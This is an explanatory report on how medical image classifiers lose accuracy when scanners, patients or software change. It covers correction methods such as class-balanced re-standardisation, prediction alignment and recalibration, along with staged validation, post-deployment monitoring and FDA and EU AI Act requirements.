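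Other training choices can matter as much as the objective. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a standard ResNet-50 network on the same three hospitals without a specialised objective. They report a Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.868 at the fourth hospital and 0.859 at the fifth. Half the test images contain tumour, so accuracy was about 93% at both. At the fifth hospital, this is more than 20 points higher than the standard model in the table, a much larger difference than those between the table's objectives.

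Researchers have also had years to develop methods by testing them on images from the same hospital. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) used a stricter comparison, holding out each of five groups of images in turn and choosing models with only data from the other four. Simple stain augmentation still improved ordinary training considerably on the held-out group, although the paper limits its conclusions to the dataset it used.

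Specialised training objectives may still help in some cases. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) introduces one, NGMM, which had the highest accuracy and the best probability estimates of the methods compared on held-out Camelyon17 hospitals. Every method used the same small convolutional network, so the comparison was fair, but it doesn't show whether NGMM would improve a large pretrained network.

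### Realigning features without labels

If a scanner shifts a model's features by a constant amount, software can estimate the shift from unlabelled images. The usual method subtracts each feature's mean over a new batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model after training as new images arrive. It addresses acquisition shift without reducing accuracy at the original site, where the hospital can keep the original settings.

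*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* found that methods using unlabelled images had only limited success on the WILDS datasets. One reason such methods can fail is that the batch mean depends on the diseases or cells in the batch as well as on the scanner. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) shows that when one class dominates a batch, the mean and variance move towards that class's values.

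Suppose a model uses a single feature to distinguish two kinds of white blood cell. The feature averages −1 for lymphocytes and +1 for neutrophils, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the model classifies a cell as a neutrophil if the value is above 0. A new scanner adds 0.8 to every value, so the averages become −0.2 and 1.8.

In a batch with equal numbers of both cells, the mean is 0.8, and subtracting it removes the scanner's effect exactly. If 90% of the cells are neutrophils, the mean is

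$$0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 1.6$$

Subtracting 1.6 lowers the average neutrophil value to only 0.2, so many neutrophils fall below the threshold of zero. The table gives the expected errors among 1,000 cells. Dividing by the standard deviation would not change these errors, because it leaves every value on the same side of zero.

| Cells in the batch | Amount subtracted | Lymphocytes misread | Neutrophils misread |
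|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lymphocytes, 500 neutrophils | None | 172 | 0 |
| 500 lymphocytes, 500 neutrophils | Batch mean, 0.8 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 lymphocytes, 900 neutrophils | None | 34 | 0 |
| 100 lymphocytes, 900 neutrophils | Batch mean, 1.6 | 0 | 310 |
| 100 lymphocytes, 900 neutrophils | Class-balanced mean, 0.63 | 5 | 9 |

The last row uses Class-Balanced Re-standardization (CBR), a method that Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested on blood cells. CBR first lets the original classifier guess each cell's type. It then calculates the mean μ_c for each guessed type c and gives all C types equal weight:

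$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_c$$

In the example, CBR subtracts 0.63 instead of the ideal 0.8 because the classifier mislabels some lymphocytes. If the scanner had shifted the values so far that the classifier labeled every cell a neutrophil, CBR would have had only one cell type to work with and could not have balanced anything.

### The blood-cell study

Sharma and Tapadiva extracted features with 15 pretrained networks and trained simple classifiers on them to recognise five types of white blood cell, using images from one source. They then tested the classifiers on three other datasets, made with different equipment. Macro-F1, the average F1 over the five cell types, was at least 0.98 on the original source for every network, but 0.25 to 0.70 on the other datasets.

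The researchers then resampled each new dataset to six different mixes of cells, which gave 18 scenarios. Ordinary re-standardisation helped when the classes were balanced, so a developer who tested only on balanced classes would have missed the harm it did on two mixes made up mostly of neutrophils. It lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on a mix that resembled normal adult blood, with 62% neutrophils, and by 0.08 on a mix with 80%.

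| Method | Average change in macro-F1 | Scenarios with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary re-standardisation | +0.032 | 6 of 18 |
| SHOT/IM, which adapts the model by favouring varied predictions | −0.029 | 10 of 18 |
| BBSE, which corrects only for class frequencies | −0.035 | 18 of 18 |
| CBR | +0.059 | 0 of 18 |

CBR improved the average score across the 15 networks in every scenario, but it lowered the score in 29 of the 270 combinations of network and scenario, by as much as 0.09. It was also unreliable on small batches. With 16 cells in the proportions of normal blood, it made results worse in 46.5% of draws, and with the recommended minimum of 32 it still did so in 34.1%.

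The classifiers' macro-F1 fell by about 0.5 on average on the new datasets, and CBR recovered only about 0.06 of that loss. All 18 scenarios came from the same three datasets and one training source, so the study does not show how well CBR would work at other laboratories.

In the same study, DinoBloom, a family of networks pretrained on blood cells, was insensitive to simulated stain changes but did badly on images from a real scanner. A network that passes a test with simulated stain changes may therefore still depend on other traces the equipment leaves in an image.

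### Correcting the scores after a scanner change

Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), developed by Roschewitz and colleagues, corrects the model's final scores instead of its features. It compares the distribution of scores on images from a new scanner with the distribution on images from a reference scanner. If 90% of reference scores are below 0.40 and 90% of the new scores are below 0.65, UPA changes a new score of 0.65 to 0.40. It does the same at other percentiles and interpolates between them.

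Researchers trained a breast-cancer model on mammograms and set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on a reference scanner. They then applied it to mammograms from three scanners from other manufacturers.

| Scanner | Youden's index before UPA | Youden's index after UPA |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

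UPA more than doubled Youden's index on the Giotto scanner and hardly changed it on the other two. On those two, it still restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, which can shift with little effect on the index. In the earlier threshold example, raising all scores by 0.5 nearly doubled false alarms but lowered the index only from 0.68 to 0.62.

About 250 unlabelled examinations were enough to fit UPA's correction. The hospital fits it separately for each scanner, so correcting a new machine does not affect an old one. UPA also restored the balance quickly after a simulated software update that sharpened the images.

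UPA assumes that the new patients have about the same rate of disease. In the threshold example with 5% prevalence, the model flags about 19% of patients. If a hospital used UPA in a clinic where half the patients were ill, the corrected model would still flag only about 19%, so sensitivity could not exceed 39%. As with the blood-cell batches, UPA would correct for a real increase in disease as if the scanner had caused it. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against using it automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) later addressed how to tell types of shift apart.

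UPA also assumes that the model still ranks patients well, because it never changes their order and so cannot change AUC. This assumption held for the scanners in the 2023 study. But *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that AUC fell substantially on other mammography scanners. These losses varied by scanner, and UPA could not repair them.

### Recalibrating with a few labelled images

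When a hospital can label some of its own images, the easiest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class model, a gap of 4 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 98%. A T of 4 reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to 73%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the diagnoses do not change.

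Sharma and Tapadiva measured the benefit by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Images used to choose T | Calibration error on the new datasets |
|---|---|
| None, no correction | 0.351 |
| Original source only | 0.308 |
| 4 labelled images from the new dataset | 0.165 |
| 16 labelled images | 0.100 |
| 32 labelled images | 0.088 |
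| All labelled images | 0.074 |

Fitting the temperature, T, on sixteen local images improved calibration far more than fitting it on the whole original test set, because the classifiers were already well calibrated on the original source. Even with a perfect T, the model would still misread as many cells, but doctors could more often tell from its stated confidence that a reading might be wrong.

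A confidence correction chosen at the original hospital can even do harm at a new one. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested classifiers built on eight pretrained networks and found that most were underconfident on familiar images. The usual correction, temperature scaling, makes such a classifier more confident, which is harmful if it is often wrong on the new images. In Koyun's tests, a temperature chosen on the original source did harm when the classifier transferred badly. Some tests changed the tissue and the diagnostic task as well as the source, so they were harder than an ordinary move between hospitals.

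A hospital can also use labelled images to choose a new decision threshold, which can correct a uniform shift in scores without UPA's assumption about prevalence. However, finding enough diseased cases is difficult. In a screening programme where 2% of people have cancer, 1,000 examinations include about 20 cancers. If the model detects 84% of them, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 16 percentage points.

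### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled images from the new site. It can address changes in scanners, patients or labelling habits if the local images represent them. Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general-purpose network on each of their three new datasets in turn, then trained a new classifier on the original source. They measured the gains in macro-F1.

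| Fine-tuned on | Gain on Matek | Gain on MLL23 | Gain on Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | +0.317 | +0.189 | +0.325 |
| MLL23 | +0.278 | +0.246 | +0.198 |
| Raabin | +0.101 | +0.061 | +0.321 |

All of these gains are larger than CBR's average of 0.059, and all extend to datasets the network had not seen in fine-tuning. Part of the benefit must come from learning to recognise blood cells, since the network had no earlier training on them. Fine-tuning on Matek lowered the score on the original source only from 0.987 to 0.982. Training the final classifier on the original source probably helped to keep this drop small.

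A team can also retrain a model to use information about the new patients, but this works only if the team has correctly identified why the model does worse on them. *The silent trial* describes a kidney-image model that did much worse on new patients, who were younger and more often had a blockage on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the affected side improved its AUC only slightly.

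Updating the whole model on new data alone may erase earlier abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that a model can forget rare conditions or particular groups of patients. They list remedies such as mixing old examples into the new training data or keeping important parts of the network fixed.

Alhamoud and colleagues found this trade-off when they simulated the arrival of COVID-19 at five hospitals. Models trained with each diagnosis sampled equally often quickly learned to recognise COVID-19 but became worse at recognising earlier diseases. Models also trained on stored older images kept their earlier accuracy but were slow to detect COVID-19.

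## What testing before and after deployment would show reliability?

A hospital has good reason to trust a model that has stayed accurate at several outside hospitals, on images with faults from a written list, and on the hospital's own incoming scans, as long as someone keeps checking it after deployment. Few developers publish tests this thorough.

### What developers test now

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies. Only 40 (18.8%) had tested a model on an independent dataset (external validation), and most of those used another public benchmark rather than scans from a hospital. Some trained on one edition of BraTS, an annual tumour-segmentation competition, and tested on another. Later editions reuse scans from earlier ones, so the same patient can appear in both the training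 and test data unless the team removes the duplicates. Among the studies that reported a Dice score, the average was 0.905 with external validation and 0.887 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the external tests were harder.

The reviewers could not extract a figure from any of the 213 studies for how much accuracy fell because of noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner or site. One study did, in effect, test robustness to degraded input. It found that its model's Dice score fell from 0.901 to 0.688 when one of the MRI sequences was missing.

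Developers of foundation models do not test much more. Xian, Baker and colleagues reviewed over 50 such models, for text or images, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. About 31% had no robustness test. The most common evidence, given for 33%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence unless readers know how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites.

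*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that validated 252 commercial radiology products on external patients. But 135 of the products had only one study. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients in each age, sex or ethnic group and the product's performance in those groups. These 77 studies cover 52 products, so a hospital could not look up how well the other 200 work in, say, women or people over 80. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

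### A test plan in six stages

The stages below are ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and a model that fails one should not go on to the next. The first four need only stored images. The model does not affect patients' care until the last stage.

| Stage | What the team does | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Divides the data by patient, so that nobody appears in both the training and the test set | The model has not learned the task |
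| External test | Runs the unchanged model on data from several hospitals that supplied no training data | Losses from new scanners, patients and labelling habits |
| Breakdown of results | Reports sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each scanner and patient group | Failures that an average hides |
| Fault test | Applies a written list of image faults and wrong inputs | Confident errors on images that curated datasets leave out |
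| Silent trial | Runs the model on one hospital's incoming scans without showing staff the results | A badly set threshold, software that mishandles files, an unexpected mix of cases |
| Prospective use | Compares patients' outcomes with and without the model | Staff misuse the results, or patients gain nothing |

GlaS was divided by visual field, so it would not meet the first stage's requirement. For the external test, the number of hospitals matters more than developers tend to assume. If a model works well at five randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. With ten hospitals, the bound is 26%. These bounds are optimistic because hospitals that volunteer for research are not a random sample. A hospital therefore needs to run its own test even after external validation.

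An average over patient groups can hide a great deal. Walston and colleagues calculate how low sensitivity could be in one group without contradicting the published figure. If the overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the patients, the worst case is that every missed patient belongs to the group:

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

Studies of one widely tested chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, found an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. Sensitivity in women could therefore be as low as 66% (1 − 0.16/0.47) if all the missed cases were women. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These calculations assume that a group's share of the patients with the disease matches its share of everyone tested, but the two may differ. The results are worst cases rather than estimates, and nothing suggests that the product performs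 so unevenly, but the overall figure cannot rule it out.

Measuring a group's sensitivity directly takes many patients. A study needs roughly 139 diseased people in each group to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. Walston and colleagues calculated that comparing men and women would take 2,798 patients in total at a prevalence of 10%. They judged 14 of 21 datasets used to validate tuberculosis software to be too small.

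Walston and colleagues note that many published validation studies already compare scanner manufacturers, but the documents that come with a product may not. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of products approved in Japan and found that only three (15%) gave results by manufacturer and none gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or individual hospital. One lung-nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer. A hospital that knew about this range could plan for it.

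*Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) warns that a model can have equal AUCs but different error rates in two patient groups, as it can at two hospitals.

For the fault test, Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a specification in advance, listing the ways an image can degrade in the intended setting and the measure of performance that must be maintained when it does. Their example for a tool that writes MRI reports covers machines from the four largest manufacturers, changes in contrast and resolution, common artefacts, and images that are not MRI scans. In some cases the tool may refuse to answer. The specification covers only changes that are likely in practice, unlike an adversarial test.

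A useful specification also needs numbers. A developer might promise that, on scans with moderate motion artefacts, the model will find at least 85% of tumours and refuse no more than 10% of scans. Without the limit on refusals, a model that refused every such scan would pass.

### Generating the new scanner's images

The simulated faults in most stress tests, such as blur or extra contrast, do not look much like a change of scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* describes a way to generate more realistic test images. The Imperial College London team trained a network on images labelled with the scanner that made them, but not with the diagnosis. To produce a test image, the network goes through three steps:

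1. It compresses a real image into a set of numbers that should describe the patient's anatomy but not the scanner.
2. It replaces the scanner label, for example changing one manufacturer's name to another's.
3. It rebuilds the image from the same numbers and the new label.

Each generated image estimates how the same patient's scan would have looked on the other machine. The patient's diagnosis does not change, so the original label still applies, and a developer can score the model on the generated images without collecting new diagnoses.

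To check the method, the team trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real X-rays from the other. They compared the real change in average precision, which summarises how many positive results are correct across all thresholds, with the change on generated images. Across 18 classifiers, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93. For sharpening, the best of five standard image alterations, the correlation was 0.30. Performance fell when classifiers moved from one manufacturer's X-rays to the other's, and rose when they moved the opposite way. Tests on generated images always showed the correct direction of change, while tests on the standard alterations did not show the improvement.

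The figure of 0.93 makes the method look better at comparing models than it is. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two tests put a pair of results in the same order, was only 0.49. The 18 results form 153 pairs, and in 81 of them the two classifiers moved in opposite directions between manufacturers. A test that always told the two directions apart, but ordered the nine classifiers within each direction at random, would have an expected τ of

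$$\frac{81}{153} \approx 0.53$$

So this experiment is good evidence that generated images can show which change of scanner will do harm, but almost no evidence that they can show which classifier will cope best. Another experiment, which changed the scanner and the patient's recorded sex together, gives slightly better evidence about classifiers. Its τ was 0.83, whereas perfectly separating the four kinds of change would alone give 0.77.

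The method was also less accurate on mammograms. The team trained breast-density classifiers on images from one scanner and predicted how much their AUC would change on images from three others. The table gives the average error of those predictions.

| New scanner | Error with generated images | Error with the best standard alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Senographe 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
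| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Generated images were clearly better on only one of the three. On the Senographe 2000D, they underestimated the loss, so a developer who relied on them would have been too confident.

The network had also trained on images from the scanners it later imitated, so a developer can use this test only for a scanner that some hospital already uses. The test reduces the need for labelled images from such a scanner but does not replace an external test.

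### From a silent trial to patients

In a silent trial, the hospital compares the model's stored answers with the diagnoses that doctors reach without it. This comparison is useful because new patients may differ from earlier ones, as they did in age and side of blockage for the kidney-image model described earlier. A silent trial also tests things that no dataset contains, such as whether the hospital's software sends the model the right series of images, but it cannot show what doctors will do with the model's answers.

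Some systems have passed that last test, and the strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without software. Without it, two radiologists read every mammogram. With it, the software scored each mammogram and only the highest-risk ones went to two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software, and false alarms hardly increased.

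Finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some may be harmless. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. In the final results, published in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the reduced reading caused many more cancers to be missed.

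MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and a single Swedish screening programme, so it does not show that the software would work as well elsewhere. PRAIM, a German study, was broader but had a weaker design. It followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for.

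In both studies, radiologists still read the images. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a specialist. At ten American primary care sites in 2017, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and it could grade about 96% of the patients. Google's system for the same disease rejected about a fifth of the photographs taken in Thai clinics. The difference is probably due in part to working conditions, because the American study trained its operators and let them dilate patients' pupils when a photograph was poor. A hospital that buys the software would also have to reproduce the trial's working conditions to get the same results.

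### Monitoring without labels

Scanners, patients and software change after a model goes into use. The quickest check compares recent images with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. Guan and colleagues describe it as raising an alarm when some measure δ of the difference between the two collections exceeds a limit:

$$\delta(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{cur}}) > \epsilon$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a simple example, compares one feature, such as average brightness, between the reference and recent images. It finds the value where the share of images below it differs most between the two collections. With 1,000 images in each collection, a gap of more than about six percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm if half of the reference images but only 40% of recent ones fall below a certain brightness. With 100,000 images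 in each, a gap of 0.6 points would raise an alarm, even though so small a change might not affect a single diagnosis. The hospital should therefore base the limit on the size of change that harms the model's performance, which it can estimate from the fault test.

The more often a hospital tests, the more false alarms it will get. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three a year when nothing has changed. A limit of three standard deviations, common in factory quality control, reduces that to about one every seven years, but small changes then take longer to detect.

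The same comparison works on the model's answers instead of the images, such as the share of scans it flags. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 10,000 scans, of which 1% show disease. It flags 90 diseased patients and 990 healthy ones, 1,080 in total, and chance moves this total by about 31 either way. If a new scanner lowers specificity to 80%, the total rises to 2,070, which is easy to notice. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, the model misses twice as many diseased patients, but the total drops only to 1,070, well within the normal variation.

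A monitor that works without labelled cases is good at detecting a changed scanner or a large increase in false alarms, but very poor at detecting missed cases of a rare disease. It also cannot distinguish a rise in flags caused by a fault from one caused by more sick people.

### Monitoring with labels

Once doctors have established the correct diagnoses, the hospital can calculate the model's performance directly. In the notation of Guan and colleagues, it raises an alarm when a measure m on recent cases falls more than a set amount below its original value:

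$$m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_{\text{val}}) - \delta_m$$

Monitoring only AUC can miss errors in a model's predicted risks. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about equally well, which is what AUC measures, but their predicted risks drifted away from the true ones. Those models used patient records rather than images, but the same can happen to an image model when prevalence or a scanner changes.

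Even with labels, a fall in sensitivity takes time to detect, because only diseased patients count. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm from a one-sided test. The usual formula gives the number of diseased cases it needs:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

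The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. At a prevalence of 1%, the hospital has to read about 6,900 scans to collect 69 diseased patients.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Diseased cases needed | Scans needed at 10% prevalence | Scans needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 69 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 85% | 253 | 2,530 | 25,300 |

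A hospital with 20,000 such scans a year would need about four months to detect the fall to 80%. By then the model would have missed about 14 patients instead of the expected seven. Detecting the fall to 85% would take 15 months. Hospitals that use the same model on similar machines could detect a fall sooner by pooling their cases, though pooling can also hide a failure at a single hospital.

These figures assume that the hospital finds out about the patients the model missed. If doctors investigate only the scans that the model flags, every known case is one it caught, and its sensitivity appears to be 100% whatever its true value. Checking a random sample of the other scans is slow because, in the example above, only about one in 900 of them contains a missed case. Later diagnoses and cancer registries identify misses more efficiently, but they can take a year or more to do so. Until then,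 the hospital depends on monitoring without labels and on doctors who report errors.

### What regulators require

An update that repairs a model can also damage it. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a company could plan to retrain a model for new scanners and commit to releasing the update only if sensitivity stays above a stated level on a separate test set. The plan is optional and covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw.

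The FDA has done less about measuring performance in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how manufacturers and hospitals should detect and respond to changes in the performance of AI devices after deployment. The request imposes no duties, but it addresses the right problem, since authorisation before sale gives little evidence of how a device will perform with a scanner that a hospital buys three years later.

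The European Union's AI Act addresses robustness more directly. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, manufacturers of high-risk systems must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, make the systems resilient to errors and faults, and take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The legal text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. These requirements apply to medical software that an outside body must assess under EU device law, which includes most diagnostic imaging products.

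Article 15 does not specify how many hospitals a manufacturer must test, which faults to include or what loss of accuracy is acceptable. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, and Xian and colleagues say that the Act lacks the detail to guide testing in a particular field. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing them as a reason for the changes.

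The amendment postponed the duties for medical devices by a year. They now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that legislators considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the Act's requirements would not have applied to them directly, but the final compromise did not move them. The Commission can still limit individual requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

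Under the amended text from the European Parliament and Council, the Act applies to products already on sale before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority could therefore determine whether an older diagnostic product ever has to meet Article 15.
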